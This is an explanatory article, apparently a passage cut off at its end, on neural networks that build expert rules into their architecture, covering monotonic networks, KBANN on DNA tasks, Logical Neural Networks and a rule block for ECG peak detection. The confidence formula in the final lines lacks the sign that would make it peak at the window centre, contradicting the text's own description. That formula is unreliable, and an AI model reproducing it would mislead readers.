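# Neural networks with expert rules and structure built into their architecture

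## What it means to build knowledge into a network's structure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Most designers choose a general-purpose form for the function and fit the rest to data. Some also use expert knowledge of the task to decide in advance which parts the network has, how they connect, or what rule one of its steps computes. For example, a pharmacologist knows that a higher dose of a cell-killing drug should not leave more cells alive, and a bank expects the risk of default to rise with debt. Designers who build such knowledge into a network want to be able to read and check its intermediate steps, and they often hope to need fewer examples.

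*Informed Machine Learning*, a survey by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), traces the idea to the 1990s, when researchers combined databases of expert rules with training data to make "knowledge-based" networks. The survey defines informed machine learning as learning from both data and prior knowledge, where the knowledge exists separately from the data and enters the process explicitly. Formally stated knowledge, such as an inequality, is much easier to build into a network than a physician's hunch.

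### Units, layers and filters

The basic part of a network is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The most familiar activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

unit value = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where ReLU(y) = max(0, y)

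Units that operate in parallel form a layer, and the values of one layer are the inputs to the next. The values a network computes between its input and output are its intermediate representation.

A toy network predicts the effect of a drug from its dose. Its middle layer has two units, A = ReLU(dose − 1) and B = ReLU(dose − 3), and its output is 0.5·A − 1·B.

| Dose | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
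|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Suppose the right answer at dose 4 is 1. The output is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, working backwards from the output. The error changes at a rate of 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1 per unit of output. Multiplying this rate by the value of A gives −3 for the first output weight, and multiplying it by the value of B gives −1 for the second. For the weight from the dose into A, the rate is −1 × 0.5 × 4 = −2, where 0.5 is A's output weight and 4 is the dose. Training then moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its rate. Subtracting 0.01 times the rate from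 each of the two output weights, and leaving the other weights unchanged, makes them 0.53 and −0.99 and raises the output at dose 4 from 0.5 to 0.6.

Convolutional layers handle inputs that have an order, such as a series of events or a grid of pixels. Each layer slides a filter, a small set of weights, along the input and computes a weighted sum at every position using the same weights. The filter (1, 0, 1) on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 2, 1, with its peak where the pattern 1, 0, 1 occurs. The middle weight is zero, so the middle step doesn't affect the sum, and a score of 2 could also come from 1, 1, 1. The stretch of input that can affect a value is its receptive field. It is three steps long here, and would be five if a second layer of three-step filters were added on top. Designers can use expert knowledge to choose its size. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based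 Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, looked for telltale patterns in sequences of five student actions, and made their filters three actions long because that was the most common length among patterns a human expert had written down.

### Three places to put a rule

Above dose 3, the toy drug network's predicted effect falls as the dose rises, a fault that a pharmacologist would spot at once. This breaks monotonicity, the rule that if x ≤ x′ and all other inputs stay the same, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

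Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will respect known relationships between inputs and outputs. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, trained the best standard networks they could find on four public datasets and then searched for violations. In one dataset, a car's predicted fuel economy should fall as its weight, engine displacement or horsepower rises. For up to half of the data points, changing just one of these features could move the prediction in the wrong direction. The highest share of data points with such violations in any of the datasets was 98%.

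*Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) lists three places where an expert rule can enter: the training data, the learning algorithm (through its loss function) and the hypothesis set, which is the set of functions the network can represent across all settings of its weights.

An expert can add knowledge through the data by including examples, perhaps from a simulation, in which higher doses have stronger effects. These examples don't constrain the network's output between the added points.

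Through the loss, the expert adds a cost for breaking the rule, which makes it a soft constraint. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge*, write the cost of violating "if x increases, the output increases" as

penalty = ReLU( f(x) − f(x + ε) )

for some small step ε. With a step of 1, the toy network pays nothing at dose 2, where the output goes from 0.5 to 1, and pays 0.5 at dose 4, where it drops to 0. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple λ of the penalty, and the network's structure stays as it was. On records of 1,000 German bank customers, Zhang and colleagues found that a rule of this type about low account balances improved the prediction of bad credit, and improved it more when they cut the training data. Their test on aircraft faults, with a simpler if-then rule, is weaker evidence. The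 F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, went from 46.5 to 49.0, but the test set held only 20 of the faults in question and scores varied by two or three points between runs.

The way a penalty is written can also add assumptions the expert never stated. In *DIM* (2025), Salim, Yu and Zhao fit a straight line to the network's predictions and penalize the network wherever its predictions rise more slowly than the line. They report better predictions on ride-hailing data from Chicago. But the penalty also applies to a curve that rises and then levels off, even though such a curve follows the expert's rule.

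A hard constraint limits the hypothesis set so that the network cannot break the rule. The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to allow only non-negative weights and activations that never decrease, while leaving the biases free. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives the short proof. If the inputs to a layer do not decrease, their sums under non-negative weights do not decrease either, and an activation that never decreases preserves the order. The same holds for each later layer, up to the output. To keep training simple, designers let each stored number take any value and use its square or absolute value as the weight. In the toy network, taking absolute values changes the −1 to 1, so the output becomes 0.5·A + 1·B and the predictions for doses 1 to 5 are 0, 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4.

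Other designs give the same guarantee. De Mathelin, Tosh and Tansey (2025), in *Addressing the Cold-Start Problem for Personalized Combination Drug Screening*, model the response of tumour samples to pairs of drugs at 100 dose levels. Their network produces one number per dose level for each component of a drug's response curve. The model takes the absolute values and keeps a running total, so increments of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 become a curve of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The curve cannot fall because every number added is non-negative. The assumption that it should never fall is specific to their library, in which every drug is a cell-killing agent.

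Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, measured how much the choice matters. They fitted small networks to 100 noisy points on a curve, under the rule that the output must not fall, and then checked the slope at 10,000 points. They repeated this 100 times.

| Method | Checked points that break the rule | Runs with no violation found | Average error on the training data |
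|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 24% | 0 of 100 | 0.078 |
| Penalty in the loss | 0.6% | 2 of 100 | 0.092 |
| Learned target for the slope | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0.096 |
| Monotone architecture | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0.085 |

The penalty removed nearly all the violations but almost never eliminated them completely. Wiedemann and colleagues explain that a penalty has no effect where the network already complies, so later training steps that improve the fit to the data can reintroduce violations. The remaining violations were tiny, with a worst downward slope of about 0.0003 in an average run, and would not matter for many purposes. But in option pricing, one of the researchers' applications, even a slight violation can imply a risk-free profit and disrupt the calculations that depend on the model.

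The third row is their own method, which trains a second network alongside the first to supply a permissible slope for the first to match. This is still a soft constraint. Zero violations at 10,000 points is a very good test result, but it doesn't rule out violations between those points, and they recommend an architectural constraint wherever one exists. Some businesses have reached the same view. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports that a credit bureau holds a patent on a network for credit-risk indicators whose weights are constrained to make it monotonic.

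### Readable and checkable

People who build knowledge into a network usually say they do it to make the network interpretable and verifiable. These are different properties, although they are often mentioned together.

An interpretable representation supports explanations that are faithful, meaning that they describe the computation the network performs, and intelligible, meaning that their intended readers can follow and use them. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue that a useful explanation needs both. A printout of a million weights, for example, is faithful but unintelligible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since someone may rely on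 it in a decision with legal consequences.

Intelligibility can be tested on people. Pinto and Paquette favour two exercises in which a reader who has only the explanation must either predict the network's output for a new input or say what change to the input would alter the output. Both exercises also catch a good deal of unfaithfulness, but faithfulness is hard to measure directly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs a range of published measures and argues that they reflect different choices about what "accurately represents the model" means. This difficulty is a reason to build the explanation into the network. If the readable parts are the whole computation, there is much less to measure, and the open question is whether people can understand those parts.

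A verifiable representation lets someone state a property mathematically and then test or prove it. A test checks chosen inputs, while a proof, or formal verification, covers every input in a stated set. A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs that differ only in dose, where the higher dose gets the lower output, as with doses 4 and 5 in the toy network. Sivaraman and colleagues translate a whole ReLU network into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

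A network needs no special structure to be proved monotonic. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) trains an ordinary network with a penalty, attempts the proof, and repeats with a higher penalty until the proof succeeds. But checking a trained network can be slow. Sivaraman and colleagues needed 48 minutes to search for the worst pair of inputs on a single feature of the small car dataset. If the design requires non-negative weights, the proof takes a few lines and holds for every network of that design, even before training.

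A layer can have provable behavior without being interpretable to experts, or be interpretable without having provable behavior. If a network has thousands of non-negative weights, its output provably never falls when an input rises, but its middle layers may still mean nothing to a pharmacologist. A medical network might instead use a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named concepts through which all information must pass. A dermatologist can understand a concept such as "irregular border", but no one has a mathematical definition of it in terms of pixels, so a solver can't check whether the network identifies one correctly.

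Both goals differ from the more common practice of explaining a finished network. Post-hoc tools such as LIME and SHAP treat the network as a black box and build a simpler approximation from its inputs and outputs. This can mislead, as the toy network shows. Someone who tests it only at doses 2 and 3 will conclude that the drug's predicted effect rises with dose, while someone who tests it only at 2 and 4 will get 0.5 both times and conclude that dose makes no difference. Both conclusions fit the outputs tested, but neither describes the network. Real tools sample more carefully, but Pinto and Paquette note that different tools often give different explanations for the same model and inputs.

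In a network that is interpretable by design, the same calculation produces both the prediction and its explanation, so the explanation is not an approximation. The network's parts may still not mean what the designer intended. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) caution in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that without explicit constraints, the intermediate values may encode spurious correlations.

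### What a restriction rules out

A hard constraint removes functions from the hypothesis set. Suppose each of two drugs is either given or withheld, and the outcome is yes or no. There are 16 possible functions from the drugs to the outcome, but only six are monotone, meaning that adding a drug never changes the outcome from yes to no. In these six, the outcome is always yes, always no, decided by the first drug alone, decided by the second alone, yes only if both are given, or yes if at least one is given. If the true function is one of the six, the constraint rules out ten wrong functions before anyone collects data. But if the drugs cancel each other, so that either works alone and the two together do not, a monotone network will be wrong however much data it gets.

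Real cases are seldom so extreme. Wiedemann and colleagues deliberately tested a slightly false rule, since the true curve dips by about 0.27 across its middle third while rising by roughly 7 overall. Random noise in the data alone accounts for an average error of about 0.080, so the unconstrained network's error of 0.078 left no room for useful improvement. The monotone architecture's error was only slightly higher, at 0.085. The penalty method had an error of 0.092 and did not ensure that the rule held. With a more flexible main network, the learned-target method reached 0.071, against 0.081 for the monotone architecture. That is less impressive than it looks, because an error below 0.080 on the training points means that the network has started to fit the noise. When the rule is true, enforcing it can leave accuracy essentially unchanged. Sivaraman and colleagues corrected the predictions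 of their trained car network just enough to restore the right order in all three features, and the squared error on test data rose from 9.33 to 9.63, far less than the variation between runs.

A less obvious drawback is that an architecture can exclude functions the rule allows. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that a network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. In the corrected toy network, each unit that switches on as the dose rises can only add to the slope, which goes from 0.5 to 1.5 at dose 3 and can't fall after that. The network therefore can't represent a drug whose effect climbs and then levels off, as many do, even though the rule allows it.

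Flipping the activation in some layers fixes this, by making units go flat at high inputs instead of low ones. For example, a flipped unit might compute min(0, dose − 3), which rises until dose 3 and then stays at zero. Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers with non-negative weights, alternating between the two kinds of activation, can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points.

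## Logical rules translated into units and weights

Monotonicity is a single rule about a network's output, but experts can often also supply rules for the steps between input and output. For instance, a molecular biologist can write if-then rules that lead from the letters of a DNA sequence, through intermediate conclusions, to a final one. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) turn such rules into a network with a unit for each conclusion, then train it on examples. They call the method KBANN.

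The set of rules is called the domain theory, and it may be incomplete and partly wrong. Each rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion, which other rules can use as a condition. The rules can't contain variables, and no conclusion can depend on itself, either directly or through other rules. McCulloch and Pitts had described in 1943 how simple units can act as logical gates. The new step in KBANN was to train a network built this way.

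### From rules to weights

One example in the paper has five rules: A if B and Z; B if C and D; B if E, F and G; Z if Y and not X; Y if S and T. Because two rules lead to B, KBANN first rewrites them with two new terms, B′ (C and D) and B″ (E, F and G), and makes B true if either is true. A single unit could not represent both rules, because it only adds up its inputs. If C and D together could switch it on, and E, F and G together could too, then some combination that satisfies neither rule, perhaps C, E and F, would also switch it on.

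KBANN then creates a unit for every conclusion, an input for every basic fact and a link for every condition. It numbers the units by level, the length of the longest path from the unit down to an input, so B′, B″ and Y are at level 1, B and Z at level 2, and A at level 3. The user can then add spare units at chosen levels for intermediate ideas missing from the rules, and inputs that an expert considers relevant but no rule mentions. KBANN also adds the missing links between neighbouring levels, each with a weight of zero. These links have no effect yet, but training can strengthen them. Finally, KBANN adds a small random number to every weight and bias, because units with identical weights might otherwise receive identical corrections and stay identical.

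The activation function is the logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net input)), where net input = sum of (weight × input) − bias

KBANN sets the weights and biases as follows.

| Part of the network | Initial setting |
|---|---|
| Link from a condition that must be true | w |
| Link from a condition that must be false | −w |
| Bias of an AND unit with P conditions that must be true | (P − ½)w |
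| Bias of an OR unit | ½w |

Towell and Shavlik found by experiment that w = 4 works well. For the rule "A if B, C, D and not E", P is 3 and the bias is 10. When the rule holds, the net input is 4 + 4 + 4 − 10 = 2, and the activation is 0.88. If D is false or E is true, the net input drops to −2 and the activation to 0.12.

The paper's argument for these settings assumes that true conditions have values close to 1, so that three of them sum to about 3w, which exceeds the bias of 2.5w. Basic facts meet this assumption, but the conclusion of another AND unit reaches only 0.88. Suppose each of an AND unit's five conditions is the conclusion of an AND rule that holds. The unit's net input is 5 × 4 × 0.881 − 18 = −0.38 and its activation is 0.41, so a true conclusion falls below the usual cutoff of 0.5. An OR unit can make the opposite error, since five inputs from rules that each have one unmet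 condition raise its activation to 0.59. At w = 4, the untrained network can't match every set of rules, although the paper describes the match as exact and refers to Towell's thesis for the proof. With w = 8, the five-condition unit would reach 0.96. But the slope of the logistic curve, which scales every correction in backpropagation, would fall from about 0.10 to 0.02 at the units below it, so those units would learn more slowly.

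Backpropagation then adjusts the weights and biases. The user can exempt rules that are simply definitions, and KBANN keeps the weights and biases of the corresponding units fixed.

A network that starts from rules gives confident answers before any training, and training with squared error barely corrects the ones that are wrong. If the output is 0.02 and should be 1, the correction is proportional to 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. Towell and Shavlik therefore use the cross-entropy loss, which makes the correction proportional to the error itself, 0.98.

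### Tests on DNA

The first test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of bacterial DNA that precede genes and where the protein RNA polymerase binds. The data consist of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long (the letters A, C, G and T). According to the rules, a promoter needs contact with the polymerase and the right conformation, or twist of the DNA. Contact needs a suitable pattern in two regions, minus-35 and minus-10, whose names give their approximate distance from the start of the gene. One of the four alternative rules for minus-10 requires the six letters TATAAT in a row.

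These rules don't classify any of the 106 sequences as a promoter. Michiel Noordewier compiled them from published descriptions of the most common letter at each position, and few real promoters have all of those letters. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) gives a probability of about 0.85 for each of three important letters in the minus-10 pattern. If the three were independent, only 61% of promoters would have all of them.

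The figures for trained systems come from leave-one-out testing, in which a system trains on 105 sequences and is tested on the remaining one, with each sequence left out once. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* page lists 4 errors for KBANN, 8 for an ordinary network trained with backpropagation, 12 for a hand-refined method from the biological literature, 13 for a nearest-neighbour method and 19 for ID3, which builds decision trees.

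The second test was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a gene's message. The parts the cell keeps are called exons, and the parts it removes are introns. The network has to classify each sequence of 60 nucleotides as an exon/intron (EI) junction, an intron/exon (IE) junction, or neither. The expert rules alone classify 61% of the sequences correctly, but mainly by labeling them "neither". They find 40% of the IE junctions and 3% of the EI junctions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)* page gives error rates for seven systems on 1,000 examples, with ten-fold cross-validation (training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation). The last column weights the classes by their approximate shares of the data, which are 50% for neither and 25% each for EI and IE.

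| System | Neither | EI | IE | Overall (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | 4.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary network | 5.3% | 5.7% | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| PEBLS (weighted nearest neighbour) | 6.9% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Perceptron (no middle layer) | 4.0% | 16.3% | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| ID3 | 8.8% | 10.6% | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| Cobweb (clustering) | 11.8% | 15.0% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 31.1% | 11.7% | 9.1% | 20.7% |

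Towell and Shavlik call KBANN's lead over the ordinary network here marginal, and it depends on how the runs are combined. When they average the errors of individual runs instead of pooling the runs, KBANN does 1.2 percentage points worse than the ordinary network with the same amount of training data.

The rules' benefit is much clearer when data are scarce. With small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's on both tasks. On promoters, it needed only about 15 examples to come within five points of its error with the full 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. The gap narrowed as data increased, and with the largest training sets KBANN's error was four points lower on promoters but two points higher on splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the splice-junction rules were too sparse to help much, or that they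 kept the network from reaching a solution very different from the rules. The second explanation fits the learning curve, because the ordinary network overtook KBANN only when it had plenty of data.

KBANN also did better than other methods that combine rules with examples. On promoters, its error rate was at least five percentage points below those of EITHER and Labyrinth-k, which revise the rules directly without a network. Part of this lead comes from backpropagation, which was more accurate on these data than the learning algorithms inside the other two systems. But KBANN also removed a larger share of backpropagation's errors than the other two removed of their own algorithms' errors.

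To find the source of KBANN's advantage, Towell and Shavlik kept the network's structure but replaced the weights and biases derived from the rules with random ones. These networks were significantly less accurate than KBANN and no better than ordinary networks. They then tried ordinary networks whose middle layer was initially linked only to the inputs named in the rules. These did worse than fully connected networks. Adding 5% of the missing links at random made them better, and they did best with 15%, but they were still significantly less accurate than KBANN. So neither the structure nor the choice of inputs explains the gain by itself. Much of the expert's knowledge is in the initial weights, which training can then change.

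In 1995, Ortega relaxed the promoter rules so that a conclusion needs only M of its N conditions. Without any learning, the relaxed rules classified 93.4% of the 106 sequences correctly, making seven errors, compared with four for KBANN and eight for the ordinary network. This test is more generous than leave-one-out, because the original rules were already known to be too strict on those sequences. The result still suggests that the rules contained most of the information before training and that their main fault was requiring every condition to hold. In a KBANN network, the same change would mean lowering an AND unit's bias from (N − ½)w to (M − ½)w and leaving every link unchanged.

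### Damaged rules

Since real domain theories contain mistakes, Towell and Shavlik deliberately introduced errors into the promoter rules and retrained the network. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm. Even with one for every two original conditions, KBANN was more accurate than an ordinary network. Reversing conditions, so that a rule required the absence of something it should have required, did the most harm, and reversing 30% of them made KBANN less accurate than the ordinary network. KBANN kept its advantage when they deleted up to 10% of the rules.

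Adding whole new rules had almost no effect, but this was an easy test because most of the random rules probably never applied. They had four conditions on average, and a rule with four conditions on DNA letters matches about one sequence in 256. Towell and Shavlik conclude that an expert should include anything that might be useful, but that leaving a rule out is better than including one that is completely false.

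A later test on an artificial puzzle gave worse results. In the second of the "MONKS" problems, an example is positive if exactly two of its six features have specified values. Towell and Shavlik started networks from 15 damaged versions of this rule. With seven of them, the network could not learn even its own training data. Replacing one correct condition with an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47% of the possible examples. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that a network given bad rules would do no worse than this, but training got stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. Even rules that training is free to change can therefore keep a network from learning an answer it could in principle represent.

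### When training changes a unit's meaning

Before training, an expert can read a KBANN network unit by unit. After training, each unit keeps its label but may no longer match it. Suppose training changes the unit for "A if B, C, D and not E" only by raising the weight of the link from an unrelated input F from 0 to 5. When B, C and F are true and D and E are false, the net input is 4 + 4 + 5 − 10 = 3 and the activation is 0.95, although the rule requires D to be true. The unit is also on when all five inputs are true, although the rule requires E to be false.

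Missing rules make this more likely. Training can't add units, so if the domain theory lacks a rule, an existing unit has to represent the missing rule as well as its own. Towell and Shavlik list this as a limitation of KBANN and describe the concepts it learns as incomprehensible to humans. A mask that blocks new links would keep F out of the unit, but it would also stop the network from correcting omissions in the rules.

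Their own suggestion is to penalise departures from the initial weights:

penalty = λ × sum of (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

Here w₀ is the weight set by the rules, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Changing a weight by 0.5 adds 0.2λ to the penalty and changing it by 1 adds 0.5λ, but no change adds more than λ. This soft constraint therefore discourages many small changes while allowing training to move a few weights far from the values set by the rules. Towell and Shavlik didn't use it in any of the paper's experiments.

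In *A Rule-Embedded Neural-Network and Its Effectiveness in Pattern Recognition with Ill-Posed Conditions*, Maruyama, Tsuda and Nakabayashi (1995) built if-then rules into several small networks, with each rule set written as an OR of ANDs. They used a training algorithm that suppresses excessive changes to the weights of those rules. They tested the system, called RENN+, on radar signals for detecting buried pipes. They report that recognition was good with two component networks and that an ordinary backpropagation network was ineffective on the same task.

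Another response is to let the weights change and then extract new rules from the trained network. The obvious method lists every combination of inputs that is sure to switch a unit on, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of links. Even with shortcuts, this method produced more than 300 rules for each of the DNA tasks. Towell and Shavlik's alternative, MofN, treats links with similar weights as interchangeable. It groups each unit's links by weight, replaces each weight with its group's average, removes groups that never affect the result, retrains only the biases, and writes out what remains as a rule.

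*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik) gives the example of a unit Z with a bias of 10.9 and seven inputs. After averaging, the links from A, C and F each have a weight of 6.1, and the other four each have a weight of 1.1. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is below the bias, while two strong inputs add up to 12.2, which is above it. The weak links therefore never change whether Z activates, so the rule is "Z if at least 2 of A, C and F".

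MofN reduced the promoter network from about 3,000 links to nine rules. Some are simple, but others are weighted sums of matching letters, and Towell and Shavlik admit that the set is "somewhat murky". On new sequences, the rules were about as accurate as the network. They were significantly more accurate than the rules from EITHER and two decision-tree methods, though the decision-tree methods did just as well on splice junctions. Training also made the conformation conditions irrelevant, so the rules required only the minus-10 and minus-35 patterns to identify a promoter. EITHER dropped the conformation rules too, which suggests that this result came from the data rather than the method.

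On the training data, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network for 99% of promoter examples and 93% of splice-junction examples. But when the network was wrong, they reproduced its answer only 10% and 31% of the time. The figures for errors probably rest on a small number of cases, because a network makes few mistakes on its training data. They still suggest that the rules are least reliable for explaining the network's errors, which are what an auditor would most want explained.

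MofN also relies on units keeping their meanings during training. It names each extracted rule after the unit's original label, so the name will be wrong if the unit's meaning has changed. Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found that the meanings "usually are quite stable", but they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

### Units that stay logical gates

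A hard constraint can prevent part of this drift. Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, point out that in the best-known earlier method of converting rules to networks, the trained units don't necessarily still behave as logical gates. In their design, every unit corresponds to a basic statement or a logical operation in a formula, and training can change the weights only within limits that preserve the operation. For inputs between 0 (false) and 1 (true), they define:

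AND = f( β − w₁(1 − x₁) − … − wₙ(1 − xₙ) )

OR = f( 1 − β + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ )

In the simplest version, f turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. The weights can't be negative. An AND unit starts from β and, for each condition, subtracts the condition's weight times how far it falls short of fully true, so a larger weight makes a condition more important. Negation is 1 − x.

The limits depend on a threshold α between ½ and 1. A value of at least α counts as true, and a value of at most 1 − α counts as false. An AND unit must be true if all its conditions are true, and false if any one of them is false:

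β − (1 − α)(w₁ + … + wₙ) ≥ α

β − αwᵢ ≤ 1 − α, for every condition i

*Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (2024) derives the second limit by setting condition i to 1 − α, the highest value that still counts as false, and all other conditions to 1. If the output is low enough in this case, it is low enough whenever condition i is false, because lowering an input can never raise the output.

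These limits prevent the fading that affects KBANN, so a true conclusion stays true however many layers it passes through. With α = 0.9, for example, an AND unit could have five conditions, each with a weight of 3, and β = 2.6. If all five conditions are at 0.9, the formula gives 2.6 − 5 × 3 × 0.1 = 1.1, which f cuts to 1. If one condition is at 0.1 and the rest are at 1, it gives 2.6 − 2.7 = −0.1, which f raises to 0.

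The guarantee limits what a unit can represent. Together, the two inequalities allow an AND unit with n conditions only if α is greater than n/(n + 1), so at α = 0.9 it can have at most eight conditions. A higher α allows more, but it also widens the range of inputs that count as neither true nor false. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (2021) describes this middle range as the region where the unit can learn freely, and α controls its size. The limits also rule out a weight of zero, because at α = 0.9, β would then have to be both at most 0.1 and at least 0.9. Applied strictly, they prevent training from dropping a condition that the expert included by mistake. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* describes uses in which designers connect a unit to every available feature and let training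 set the unwanted weights to zero. In those uses, the second limit can't apply to the features that drop out.

Riegel and colleagues also give each unit a lower and an upper bound on how true its statement is. Bounds of 0 and 1 mean that nothing is known, and a lower bound above the upper one means there is a contradiction. Computation can run in both directions along a rule. Suppose "if promoter, then contact" is certain, and contact is at most 0.1 true. With equal weights of 1, the truth value of the rule is the smaller of 1 and 1 − promoter + contact, so promoter can't be above 0.1 either. Each pass can only tighten the bounds, so for rules without variables the process always converges. The training loss includes a measure of contradiction, so training can reduce the weight of rules that conflict with the data or with each other.

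All this preserves the meaning of AND, OR and NOT, but not the meaning of the statements they connect. This hardly matters in the DNA tasks, because each basic statement gives the letter at a known position, but it matters a great deal when rules act on features that another network has learned.

Some designs leave training even less to change. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *INN*, start from the observation that manufacturers like rule-based systems because engineers can understand them, but that the thresholds engineers write into the rules are often not the best ones. Their network takes its architecture from the engineers' rules and learns the thresholds using a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve like the logistic, with an adjustable centre. Such a curve can be written as

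degree of truth = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c)))

where c is the threshold and k sets how sharp it is. Take a made-up rule that a furnace is too hot above 200 degrees, with k = 0.5. A reading of 196 gives 0.12, or mostly false. If training moves c to 194, the same reading gives 0.73. An engineer can compare the new threshold with the old one and decide whether six degrees is plausible, which is much easier than interpreting a changed weight inside a KBANN unit.

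Chen and colleagues tested INN in a simulation and on quality data from semiconductor manufacturing, and report that learning the thresholds improves prediction. Ortega's result on promoters also suggests that changing thresholds alone can help a lot when the rules include the right conditions. However, changing thresholds cannot add an important condition that the rules leave out.

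## A block of rules placed between two learned stages

KBANN's promoter rules could refer directly to the network's inputs, but rules like these are hard to write for signals and images. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, might consist of 125 voltages per second for 12 seconds, or 1,500 numbers. No cardiologist has a rule about the 700th voltage, and if the recording starts a fifth of a second later, every value moves 25 places earlier in the list. Cardiologists do have rules about heartbeats, such as how far apart they should be, but applying those rules requires finding the heartbeats first.

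One option is to calculate a fixed set of summary features and apply logic to them. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) describes a network that learns thresholds and logic rules over such features. The features are chosen in advance, and they limit how accurate the rules can be. On one dataset, the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 0.998 with one standard set of features and 0.944 with another.

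Wang (2018), in *ReNN*, lets a network learn the features and puts the expert's rules after it:

F = f(X), R = r(F), Y = g(X, R)

The first network, f, finds local patterns in the input X and produces a feature map F. The rule block, r, is an ordinary program that applies the expert's rules to F. A second network, g, combines the result R with the original input to predict Y. In a face detector, for example, F might mark possible eyes, noses and mouths, and r might check their relative positions. Wang puts the rules in the middle because most expert knowledge is about such features, and because a learned final stage can balance the rules against the signal and resolve conflicts between them.

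### Heartbeats that vote for one another

Wang's test task is to find the R-peak, the tall spike in each heartbeat. Movement and muscle activity can produce similar spikes. Each output of f depends on about 80 samples, or 0.64 seconds, enough to cover the shape of one heartbeat. But at 75 beats per minute the peaks are 0.8 seconds apart, so f can't compare a spike with the beats on either side, and the rule block supplies that context.

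It starts with the clearest peaks in F and measures the intervals between them, keeping only those from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds long and discarding outliers. From the rest it calculates the mean interval and the standard deviation, called SDNN. Then, for every moment t, it checks for other peaks at roughly one, two or three intervals before and after t. Each check covers a window of time, and for a beat k intervals away the window's width is

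width = 6 × √k × SDNN

If intervals vary independently, the total length of k intervals has a standard deviation of √k × SDNN. The window extends three standard deviations to each side of the expected time. The table shows the distances from t that the windows cover when the mean interval is 0.8 seconds.

| Intervals away (k) | SDNN 0.03 s | SDNN 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 to 0.89 s | 0.50 to 1.10 s |
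| 2 | 1.47 to 1.73 s | 1.18 to 2.02 s |
| 3 | 2.24 to 2.56 s | 1.88 to 2.92 s |

The rule uses up to six non-overlapping windows, three on each side. When the SDNN is 0.03 seconds, the first window is 0.18 seconds wide and all six fit. When the SDNN is 0.1 seconds, the windows for k = 2 and k = 3 overlap, so only four remain.

Those four windows are also so wide that they can support a false peak. Suppose a noise spike falls exactly halfway between two beats, and the beats around it happen to be evenly spaced. The nearest real peaks are 0.4, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8 seconds away on each side. None of these falls in a narrow window, but the wide window for k = 2 contains two of them, which count as support for the spike. The rule therefore has less evidence when the rhythm is irregular, and that evidence is less reliable. If the rule finds no usable windows, it sets R to zero.

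The value of R at time t is an average of the highest feature value in each window, with narrower windows counting for more. Wang also multiplies each vote by a confidence w, which should be highest when the peak is at the centre of its window. The published formula is

w = 1 / (√(2π) × l) × e^((p − c) / (2l²))

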